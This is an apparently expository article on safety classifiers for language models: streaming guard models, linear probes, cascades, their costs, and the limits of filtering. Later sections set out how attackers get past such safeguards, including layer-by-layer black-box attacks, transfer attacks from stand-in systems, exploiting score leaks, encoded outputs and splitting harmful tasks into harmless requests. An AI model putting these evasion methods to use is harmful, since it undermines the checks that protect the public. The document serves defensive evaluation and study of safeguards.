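The streaming version of Qwen3Guard gives its verdicts through two small classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer, instead of writing them as words. Both classifiers are attached to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. The prompt goes to the protected model and the guard model at the same time. If the surrounding software lets the conversation continue, the guard model receives each new token as the protected model produces it, and labels the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe. It never reprocesses earlier tokens, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

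A streaming guard model has many chances to raise a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses the usual test rule, which counts an answer as unsafe if the guard model flags it at any point. If a guard model wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, and these errors were independent, it would flag 63% of harmless answers that are 1,000 tokens long (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The streaming Qwen3Guard therefore acts only when it flags two tokens in a row, which in this example would reduce the figure to about 0.1% if errors on successive tokens were independent. The real benefit must be smaller, because a guard model that misreads a passage at one token will probably misread it at the next. Versions of *PGuard* that carry a memory of earlier tokens give steadier scores. Of the answers that one such version flagged, about 93% kept a score above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row, compared with 60–69%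 for versions without memory.

Qwen3Guard was only about two points less accurate on average when it checked unfinished text. The Qwen team also had people mark the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the guard model's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. Kavumba and colleagues used the same answers to compare it with StreamGuard, counting a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. The largest StreamGuard model was on time for 92.6% of answers and missed 4.9%, while the largest Qwen3Guard in its strict mode was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%.

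These figures are weaker evidence about timing than they seem. All 813 answers were harmful, and in 91% of them the marked sentence was the first one, so a guard model that flagged everything at the first word would get a perfect score. A separate test on harmless answers suggests that neither model does this, since both wrongly flagged only about 4.5% of answers that resembled harmful ones. But neither result shows how well the models handle an answer that turns harmful on its second page.

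The same caution applies to *PGuard*. Of the harmful answers it caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length, but this figure excludes the harmful answers it missed. *PGuard* also uses the protected model's internal activations, which already reflect the prompt, so an early flag may be a reaction to the prompt rather than the answer.

### What happens after a block

The simplest way to block an answer is to return empty text, as in the formula, though a stock refusal is slightly more polite. The user sees only the refusal if the block comes before the answer begins, but is left with part of an answer if it comes in the middle. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* says that developers who build on Claude then receive the text up to the cut and a code that marks a refusal, but no message to show the user, so they have to write one. They also pay for the tokens that the model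 produced before the cut.

The code is useful because a program can't easily determine from the text alone why an answer ended. Anthropic returns it when a streaming classifier stops an answer. A request that fails the company's input or copyright checks produces an error instead, and when Claude itself declines, the refusal is ordinary text.

An operator can also pass the request to another model. In 2025, Anthropic's *handling stop reasons* suggested that developers who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try the older Sonnet 4. The company has since automated this for some models, including Claude Fable 5, whose refused requests typically go to Opus 4.8, according to Spokes Wiki's *Claude API*, a third-party summary. After a false alarm, the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. If the request was harmful, a weaker model should be less able to help with it,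 but only if that model lacks the dangerous knowledge or has adequate safeguards of its own.

A system can also go back and have the model try again. The Qwen team combined its streaming guard model with a method called CARE, which holds back the latest 40 tokens. When the guard model flags something, the system deletes the held text, prompts the protected model to reflect on the problem and lets it continue, with up to five retries. With a small Qwen model that wasn't using its reasoning mode, the share of safe answers to a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Answer quality also improved, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

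Retrying after the guard model blocks an answer works better when the protected model has produced harmful text by accident than when it is under attack. Suppose an attacker can make the protected model produce harmful text every time, and the guard model misses 5% of such texts. A single attempt gets through 5% of the time, but with five retries the chance that at least one of the six attempts gets through rises to 26% (1 − 0.95⁶), if the misses are independent. If the system refused instead of retrying, the attacker would at least have to send a new prompt to try again.

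In *PGuard*, the operator chooses whether the system stops a flagged answer, steers it in another direction or only reports the flag. Reporting alone doesn't protect anyone at the time, but it lets the operator try out a new guard model without annoying users.

### Long conversations and tool calls

In a conversation, *q* is everything that came before the latest answer. Qwen3Guard's instructions for complete texts include the conversation, but the model is instructed to judge only the last message. The earlier messages matter because a user can spread a request over several turns, none of which is alarming on its own. These messages also stay in the history after a block. Anthropic warns that refusals will continue until the developer removes or rewrites the turn that triggered the refusal or clears the history, so one false alarm can block the rest of a long, harmless conversation.

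Guard models may also lose track of what came earlier. One version of *PGuard* summarises the past with several running averages, in which the weight of a token declines with distance:

*relative weight after n tokens = exp(−n / λ)*

where λ sets how long the average remembers. With λ = 100, a token from 300 tokens back has about 5% of the weight of the current one. *PGuard* combines short and long averages for this reason, and the protected model's activations carry some memory of their own. Tests on long texts are still limited. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, cut the recorded attacks in their classifier comparison to 20,000 tokens, far less than a long coding session can produce.

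Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the output even longer. This reasoning is often informal and disorganised. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged the harmful content within 128 tokens in only about 67% of 569 samples that included such reasoning.

When a language model works as an agent, it also writes tool calls, which are commands for other software to carry out, such as to send an email or delete a file. Streaming matters less here because the software needs the complete command anyway and can wait for the guard model to check it before running it. But a mistake may do more harm, since nobody can recall a sent email.

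A tool call is also harder to judge from its text. Whether a command to delete a folder is harmful depends on whether the user wanted the folder deleted. The instruction may not come from the user, since an agent also reads web pages and documents in which somebody else can plant commands, an attack known as prompt injection. McKenzie and colleagues mention leaked information and unauthorised calls to other software as possible results. To catch harmful calls, a guard model would need the user's request, the material the agent has read and the proposed command. It would then have to judge whether the command serves the request, and a policy that lists forbidden topics is little help with that.

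Cutting off an agent, unlike cutting off a paragraph, can also leave a task half done. If the block comes at the tenth step, the first nine have already happened, and an agent that was moving a company's files may leave them in two places. Anthropic's *stop reasons* describes how the program that runs the agent can read from the final result whether the model refused. The developer has to decide in advance whether the program should then undo the earlier steps, hand the task to another model or call a person.

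## Linear probes and cascades: making the check cheap

A guard model has to read every exchange, including the vast majority that are harmless, so the computation it needs grows with the service's total traffic. According to Anthropic, the first Constitutional Classifiers increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%. The exchange classifier uses 50% more computation than Anthropic's later rebuild of that system. If the rebuild uses about as much as the original, the exchange classifier would add more than a third to the computation needed to run the model.

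Such percentages depend on the protected model. A classifier that adds 20% to the compute used by one language model adds only 10% to that of a model that uses twice as much. Comparing the guard systems directly is safer. Cunningham and colleagues do this by setting the compute used by the rebuilt system, with its separate input and output classifiers, at 100. On this scale, the exchange classifier uses 150.

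### Screening everything and rechecking a few exchanges

Most exchanges are so plainly harmless that even a weak classifier can clear them. A cascade takes advantage of this. A cheap classifier screens all the traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to an expensive classifier, which decides whether to block them. The average cost is

*cost per exchange = c_cheap + e × c_expensive*

where *e* is the share of traffic that the cheap classifier escalates.

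In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units, less than half as much as running the second-stage classifier on everything. The first-stage classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so escalating fewer exchanges would save little and could not bring the total below 0.333. A first-stage classifier that used almost no compute would bring it down to about 0.1.

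This cascade uses 27.8 units of compute, on a scale where the exchange classifier uses 150. Much of the saving came from a newer compute-intensive classifier and more efficient software, which reduced compute by a factor of three even without the cascade.

A cascade also changes how errors combine. A harmful exchange now gets through if either classifier misses it, rather than only if both do. Suppose the first classifier misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second, which uses more compute, misses 5% of those it receives. The system then misses 2% + 98% × 5% = 6.9%. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. This produces many false alarms, but each one only uses some extra compute, because the second classifier can still clear the exchange.

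### How a linear probe turns activations into a score

To reduce the computation needed for the first check further, Cunningham and colleagues reuse calculations the protected model already makes. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent the text so far. Normally, only the next layer uses them. A linear probe uses these activations to estimate whether the exchange is harmful.

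The probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it has learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. For token *t*, with activations *a₁* to *aₙ*, this gives a logit:

*z_t = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b*

The sigmoid function then converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

*p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t))*

Llama Guard's score follows the same curve, with the difference between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" in place of *z_t*.

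Anthropic's probe uses the activations from all layers at once, and it performed worse when Cunningham and colleagues gave it fewer layers. Training it on more than about a quarter of their data did not improve it.

The score at a single token is unreliable, because an odd word can produce a sudden spike. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

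*z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16*

Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have −2. On its own, that token would score 0.9997 and stop the answer. The average over all 16 tokens is about −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20, so the answer continues. Shorter and longer windows both let more attacks through, the longer ones presumably because they dilute a short harmful passage.

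In live use, the probe has a running average instead, which mixes each new logit with the previous average:

*average_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × average_{t−1}*

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the newest token gets. The system has to store only one number between tokens, instead of the last 16 logits.

### Training without penalising harmless beginnings

Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are. At each position, the penalty is −ln(*p*) if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, where *p* is the score from the averaged logit. An ordinary loss is the average of these penalties.

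Cunningham and colleagues give the positions different weights, using a function called softmax:

*loss = Σ g_t × penalty_t, where g_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)*

The weights *g_t* sum to one, and positions with high logits get most of the total. The constant τ determines how unequal the weights are, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

Take an invented harmful answer with two harmless passages followed by two passages of dangerous instructions, and treat each passage as one position:

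| Passage | Averaged logit | Penalty | Weight | Weight × penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless opening | −4 | 4.02 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| More harmless text | −4 | 4.02 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Instructions begin | 2 | 0.13 | 0.119 | 0.015 |
| Instructions continue | 4 | 0.02 | 0.880 | 0.016 |

The probe classifies all four passages correctly, but an ordinary loss would still be 2.05. The two harmless passages would account for 98% of it, so training would push their scores up. The weighted loss is 0.03, and less than a tenth of it comes from the harmless passages.

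Training on a harmless answer that begins with the same two passages lowers their scores. With the weighted loss, the harmful answer does little to raise them, so the scores can stay low.

A probe that gives a harmful answer low scores throughout still incurs a high loss. If all four logits were −4, each passage would have a weight of a quarter and the loss would be 4.02. To get a low loss, the probe has to score at least one passage high, but nobody has to label where the harm starts.

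In a harmless answer, the same weights make a single false alarm increase the loss sharply. If one of four passages had a logit of 4 and the others −4, nearly all the weight would fall on the false alarm, and the loss would be 4.01, compared with 1.02 for an ordinary average. This heavy penalty suits streaming, where one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

Averaging the logits and weighting the loss each made the probe more robust, and using both worked best. The finished probe let through slightly more of Anthropic's recorded attacks than a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5.

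### What a probe costs

A probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so its cost per token is about

*2 × number of layers × activations per layer*

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation a linear probe needs on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They give the model 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe that reads every layer needs 377,000 operations per token. They compare this with a separate guard model with four billion parameters, which needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

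The paper seems to give the wrong dimensions for Gemma 3 27B. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376 for that model. The paper's number of layers matches the older Gemma 2 27B, whose configuration file on Hugging Face lists 46 layers and a width of 4,608. With the right dimensions, the probe needs about 667 thousand operations per token, and the separate guard model still needs about 12,000 times as many.

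*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the protected model's size. Retraining only the protected model's final layer as a detector performed better than separate classifiers a quarter of that model's size.

Only someone who runs the protected model can get its activations, so a company that rents a language model through an API can't attach a probe to it. Developers also need to train a new probe for each protected model, since the same activation can mean something different in another model.

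### Anthropic's production system

In Anthropic's final design, a probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. For these exchanges, the system combines both logits:

*z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier*

If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −3, the combined logit is 0.3 and the score is 0.57. If both logits are 3, the score is 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 would block only the exchange that both score as harmful. A very high logit from the probe can still outweigh a moderately low one from the classifier.

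The cascade formula explains why this system is so cheap. The probe costs almost nothing and the expensive classifier handles 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. The relative costs that Cunningham and colleagues report fit this well:

| System | Relative cost | Saving against the exchange classifier | Saving against the separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
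| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.5-fold | – |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | – | None (costs 1.5 times as much) |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5.4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 43-fold | 29-fold |

All four refused less than 0.1% of live traffic, and the cheapest also did best against human attackers.

In the proceedings abstract, Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four. The saving is about 29-fold against the separate classifiers. They report a 5.4-fold saving in a different abstract on the conference website, but that figure is for the cascade without a probe.

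They also report a 100-fold reduction in computation on recorded exchanges, this time compared with running the Haiku classifier on everything. With 5.5% of live traffic escalated, the same comparison gives a reduction of only about 18-fold. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4, which is plausible because 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

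### Why a probe and a classifier complement each other

Adding the probe's logit to the classifier's makes the verdict more accurate and reduces the compute needed. On the recorded attacks, a probe combined with the Haiku classifier did substantially better than either alone. It also beat a combination of the Haiku classifier and a smaller language model, even though that pair takes more compute to run.

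Averaging two scores helps most when their errors are different. If both scores have errors of the same typical size and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

*variance of the average = variance of one score × (1 + ρ) / 2*

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.3, it removes 35%.

Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by each classifier's score and compared the rankings to estimate how similar the classifiers are. The probe's ranking differed more from the Haiku classifier's than the smaller language model's ranking did. This suggests that the probe and the Haiku classifier tend to miss different attacks, because a low score on an attack is usually an error. All of these classifiers learned from similar data, but the two language models process the text from scratch, while the probe uses the protected model's representation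 of it.

The test somewhat favours the combinations, because Cunningham and colleagues chose each logit's weight using the same attacks they then tested on. This probably matters little when combining the probe with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is less encouraging. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that people often recommend combining safeguards on the assumption that their errors are independent, without measuring whether this is true. If two safeguards let through shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the same harmful prompts, and either can block, the share that gets past both is

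*p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, for example, both miss 5.5%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards, including a guard model and two linear probes, around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests succeeded. Pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. About 71% of this apparent overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Even two runs of attacks on the unguarded model had a correlation of 0.62.

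So the experiment doesn't show whether these safeguards share weaknesses or fail independently. It also doesn't show whether a probe complements a guard model, because the guard model blocked almost everything and left too few misses to compare. Anthropic's recorded attacks remain the best direct evidence that the two complement each other, but they come from one company's system and one area of harm.

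### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google has also put probes into its Gemini chatbots. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe experiments with probes that read only the prompt and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because a request to find a weakness in a program can look the same whether the user wants to repair the program or attack it.

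The simplest linear probe averages its logits over the whole prompt, which fails when the prompt is very long. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens, most of it computer code, contains a harmful request of 100 tokens. If the request has a logit of 5 at every token and the code has −2, the average is −1.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt would catch the request, but would also give the probe 900,000 chances to raise a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues tested several compromises on prompts of about this length:

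| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probe in the last row also contains a small neural network and learns which tokens to weight more heavily, so it is not strictly linear. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts. Another probe, which they trained on long prompts, had a slightly lower overall error, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

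Anthropic's probe also uses a running average, so Google's results are a reason to check it for false alarms in conversations much longer than the 20,000 tokens in Anthropic's test. Those results may not apply to Anthropic's probe, though, because Google's running-average probe was trained without Anthropic's weighted loss.

Probes take so little compute to train that Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best version. This reduced errors a little, but choosing a better design reduced them by over 13 times as much.

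Google's cascade has two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is low, treats it as an attack if the score is high, and sends everything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower error than sending every prompt to Flash, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty in these measurements is large, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Anthropic's system rechecks every exchange its probe flags, while Google's saves some compute by not rechecking the most suspicious prompts. But nothing corrects Google's probe when it gives a wrong score outside the two thresholds.

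### Other signs of harm in the activations

Several other studies from 2026 also found that a model's activations contain useful information about harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measured how this information changes across layers. At each layer, they looked for the direction in the activations that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and measured how far the activation at a prompt's last token points that way. This value starts near zero and rises steadily through the later layers for harmful prompts, but stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. This may help explain why Anthropic's probe works best when it uses all layers.

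Mohammad and Bayazıt summarise each prompt's curve in seven numbers, such as its overall rise and the layer where it first becomes high. A classifier with only 288 parameters turns them into a verdict. With activations from the open-weight model OLMo2-7B, it had an average F1 of 89.3 on eight test sets, while the best of four guard models had 87.8. They claim that the method beat all four guard models on jailbreaks whichever language model supplied the activations, but their own results show that with the other three language models it did worse than the two best guard models. They also don't name the guard models, so others can't easily repeat the comparison.

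*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports tests of small detectors that read only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 was 99% on one set of jailbreak prompts, but only 83% and 84% on two broader test sets. The detectors have 12.6 million parameters, far more than a linear probe on the same layer but less than 0.2% as many as the language model.

A possible objection to all such detectors is that, unlike a separate guard model, they depend on the network under attack. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) partly answers this by showing that when a jailbreak stops a model from refusing, the model's middle layers still react strongly to the harmful content, so a detector can pick up the request. Anthropic similarly argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. However, Kramár and colleagues found, as did Alotaibi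 and Ahmed, that attackers who adapt to probes still get through.

Activations may be especially useful for checking agents, because a series of tool calls can be dangerous even when no single message is harmful. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that guard models' verdicts miss this kind of risk, although it can be detected in their activations. The direction for this risk is almost at right angles to the one for harmful content, so a high value on one indicates almost nothing about the other. A developer with a probe for dangerous text would therefore need to train another for dangerous sequences of actions.

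## What attackers can see and do, and what no filter can rule out

How hard it is to get past a guard model depends on what the attacker can observe, how many attempts they can make and what they want from the protected model, so an attack success rate means little without these details.

McKenzie and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can test each layer of a defence separately and by how much they learn about each one. With black-box access, an attacker sees only the system's replies and whether it accepted or rejected a text. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the scores and can calculate how a change to the text would affect them.

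| What the attacker has | What he gains | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| The protected model's weights | Answers with no guard model in the way | Open-weight language models |
| The guard model's weights | Exact scores for any text, in private | Published guard models |
| The guard model's scores | A sign that a change helped, even while the system still blocks the text | Classifiers that a company also offers as a separate service |
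| Knowledge of which layer blocked him | The layer to work on next | Services whose layers refuse in different ways |
| Only a signal that the system blocked him | Very little until every layer accepts his text | Services that reveal nothing about their layers |
| A stand-in system | Practice before he contacts the real one | Anything he can assemble from public models |

Anyone who has the protected model's weights can run it without the guard model. A guard model therefore protects against misuse mainly when the developer keeps those weights private and users reach the protected model through a service.

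Such a service may still use a published guard model. An attacker who guesses which model it is can download it and test texts on his own computer as often as he likes, and the operator never sees his failed attempts.

Scores help an attacker because they show partial progress. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a change to a prompt lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.93. The system blocks both versions, so only an attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped. McKenzie and colleagues had this problem with Claude Opus 4, where an automated search made no progress while the system blocked every attempt.

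In their main experiments, McKenzie and colleagues assume an attacker who has to send every prompt through the whole system but can tell which layer stopped it. A stock refusal looks different from one that the protected model wrote, and the delay before a refusal can also reveal which layer it came from. They doubt that developers can hide this information completely, since computer systems often leak data in unexpected ways.

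An attacker can also develop an attack on a stand-in and then use it on the real system, which is called a transfer attack. This works only if the two systems share some weaknesses. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $1,000 on computing time for their black-box attack and about $30 for a transfer attack prepared on a stand-in whose scores they could see, not counting the considerable cost of earlier experiments. Both attacks had some success.

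### Budget, skill, aim and the risk of a ban

Two attackers with the same access may differ in money, skill and patience. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how a developer could include these differences in an estimate of risk. They consider a novice with less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the relevant field, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer hires testers who are better at evading safeguards than this novice, and measures how long they need to get a set of harmful requests answered.

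Clymer and colleagues then treat the safeguards as a delay:

*p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)*

Here *r* is the number of requests the novice makes, *Q* is how many he would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the number of days he spends evading safeguards to get them answered. The functions *p* give his chance of success after a given number of days. Suppose he needs 200 answers and would ask for 10 a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, he needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. Safeguards reduce the risk because some people who would persist for 20 days will give up before 50.

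How fast *E(r)* grows depends on whether the attacker has a universal jailbreak. If he needs a new jailbreak for each question and each takes two hours to find, 200 answers take him 400 hours. If he finds a universal jailbreak in 100 hours, he needs little extra time however many questions he asks. But an attacker who wants only one answer needs only two hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and that the numbers it requires are highly uncertain.

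An attacker's skill matters less if he can buy or copy a jailbreak that an expert has found. Clymer and colleagues would therefore let the testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks with as much money as a novice might have.

Failed attempts also put the attacker's account at risk. McKenzie and colleagues say that Anthropic would have banned them for sending so many harmful requests if it had not approved their experiments. Clymer and colleagues count bans as lost time. Their testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time needed to open a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get round the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

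Suppose a service bans an account after 20 blocked attempts and a replacement takes two days to set up. An attacker who needs 300 attempts goes through about 15 accounts and spends four weeks replacing them. If he practises on a stand-in model first, he may avoid most of this delay.

### The arithmetic of layers and retries

Suppose a system has three layers, each of which lets 1 harmful attempt in 100 through. If their errors are independent, 1 attempt in a million gets past all three. An attacker who sees only that the system blocked him needs a million attempts on average.

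An attacker who knows which layer blocked him may be able to solve the layers one at a time. He needs about 100 attempts to get past each layer, so about 300 in total, provided that he can keep what worked against one layer while he works on the next. With *k* layers that each let through a share *p*, the average number of attempts is

*all layers at once: (1/p)ᵏ*

*one layer at a time: k/p*

The solutions also have to work together, because a change that gets a prompt past one layer may trigger another or confuse the protected model. If only one combination in ten works, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts, still far fewer than a million. McKenzie and colleagues' black-box attack worked layer by layer in this way.

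Layers may also share a blind spot, a kind of harmful exchange that none of them recognises. If a share *s* of attempts falls into it, and each layer misses a share *q* of the rest independently, then

*share that gets through = s + (1 − s) × qᵏ*

This share can't fall below *s*, however many layers the operator adds. The table compares independent layers with layers that have a shared blind spot of 0.1%. In both cases, each layer on its own misses 1 attempt in 100.

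| Layers | Gets through if errors are independent | Gets through with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

With the blind spot, the third layer adds almost nothing. A developer who tests each layer separately and multiplies the results won't notice the problem. Finding it requires testing the whole system, and a blind spot this small takes thousands of attempts to detect.

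Attackers can also try repeatedly. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% over 299. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, the chance over 100 attempts is only 0.01%.

These figures hold only if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. An average of 1% could instead mean that the system always answers one question in 100 and always blocks the other 99, in which case repeating a blocked question achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from his failures will do better than these figures.

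### How attacks make answers worse

An attacker who gets past the guard model may still get a low-quality answer. Many attacks disguise the request or the answer, so the protected model has to handle the disguise as well as the question. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named this loss of quality and measured it on models trained for the study to refuse harmless questions. The study used subjects such as biology and mathematics because the answers were easy to check.

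Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Its accuracy was 74.2% normally, but 49% under one disguising technique and 32.3% under another. Random guessing would give 25%, so the loss is larger than it looks. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, then

*share of questions it can really answer = (accuracy − 25%) / 75%*

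This share falls from 66% to 32% with one technique and to 10% with the other. Because the two results differ so much, Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could probably find techniques that do less damage.

More recent results support this warning. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how 28 jailbreaks affected Claude models' scores on five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost only 7.7%. Even with this loss, Opus 4.6 did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak, so an attacker can get better answers by jailbreaking a new model than by asking an older one openly.

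These figures may slightly understate the loss in practice, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions for each jailbreak and test and kept the best result. Real attackers have no answer key to check which way works best, though they could practise on harmless questions.

Jailbreaks that evade a guard model more reliably don't necessarily make the answers worse. One automated attack got past Anthropic's classifiers almost every time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks lowering the quality of answers when arguing that a model is safe.

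The jailbreaks reduce performance more on questions that require reasoning. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. This pattern is tentative because it is based on only five tests. In an early experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%.

Small losses in accuracy can also add up over a long task. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole procedure is right 36% of the time. Reducing the accuracy of each step by 7.7%, to about 87.7%, lowers this to 7%. The lower accuracy would protect best against a novice who can't recognise a wrong step. It would protect much less against an expert, or against someone who asks for computer code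 and can run it to test it. It would offer no protection where the text itself does the harm, as with threats or hate speech, because these don't need to be accurate.

### Harmful programs and secret codes

Better guard models would lower the miss rates in these calculations, but there are mathematical limits on what any filter can do. A filter here is any program that reads a text and decides whether to let it through.

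*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) first considers filters that judge computer programs, which language models often write. Suppose a filter could always tell whether running a program would do harm. For any program X, we could write a new one that first runs X in isolation, where it can't damage anything, and then deletes the user's files. The new program does harm only if X eventually stops, so the filter's verdict would reveal whether X stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so no such filter can exist. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

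The theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter that blocks whatever it can't confirm as harmless could avoid all misses, but it would raise false alarms. Glukhov and colleagues cite virus detection as evidence that judging programs is hard in practice too, but antivirus software is useful despite its mistakes.

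They also prove a result about texts of limited length. Suppose the protected model can write its answer in any reversible code the user chooses, and the filter sees only the coded answer. Any harmless-looking text could then be a harmful one in code. A filter that must block every text that might hide a harmful one therefore has to block everything, and the only other consistent policy is to allow everything.

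This proof assumes that the model can apply any code without errors. Models in 2023 often couldn't, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models handle disguised text much better. The proof also assumes that the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues note that it doesn't cover a filter that considers both the prompt and the answer, so it is a reason to use an exchange classifier rather than an argument against guard models in general.

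### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues' most practical argument concerns tasks that an attacker can split up. A harmful result *w* may consist of harmless parts *e₁* to *eₙ*, which a plan *S* combines:

*w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)*

A malicious program may consist of functions that ordinary programs also use. If the attacker asks for each function in a separate conversation, a guard model that checks one conversation at a time has no access to the overall plan. This limit applies to input, output and exchange classifiers and to linear probes.

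The attacker has to know how to divide the task and put the parts back together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that any forbidden text consists of harmless letters, but asking for the letters one by one is useless to someone who doesn't already know the text. In theory, a system that can give only two answers can leak one bit of information per request. At eight bits per character, a text of 3,600 characters would take 28,800 requests, so in practice a limit on requests would stop this kind of leak.

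*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) offers a way to measure how much an attacker gains from splitting a task. For a set of harmful tasks *T*, it compares the share he completes by attacking a strong model that tends to refuse with the share he completes by asking a weaker model directly:

*gain(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)*

If an attacker completes 60% of the tasks when he uses the strong model, and the weak model alone completes 55%, the strong model adds only five percentage points. The gain can be large only on tasks too hard for the weak model. Developers should therefore worry most about hard tasks that can be split into harmless questions. To catch these tasks, developers would have to look for patterns across a user's conversations. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where monitoring users and restricting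 access are standard practice.

### When the model can outthink the filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have much less computing time than the language model they protect. Most guard models are filters of this kind because operators want the check to use little compute.

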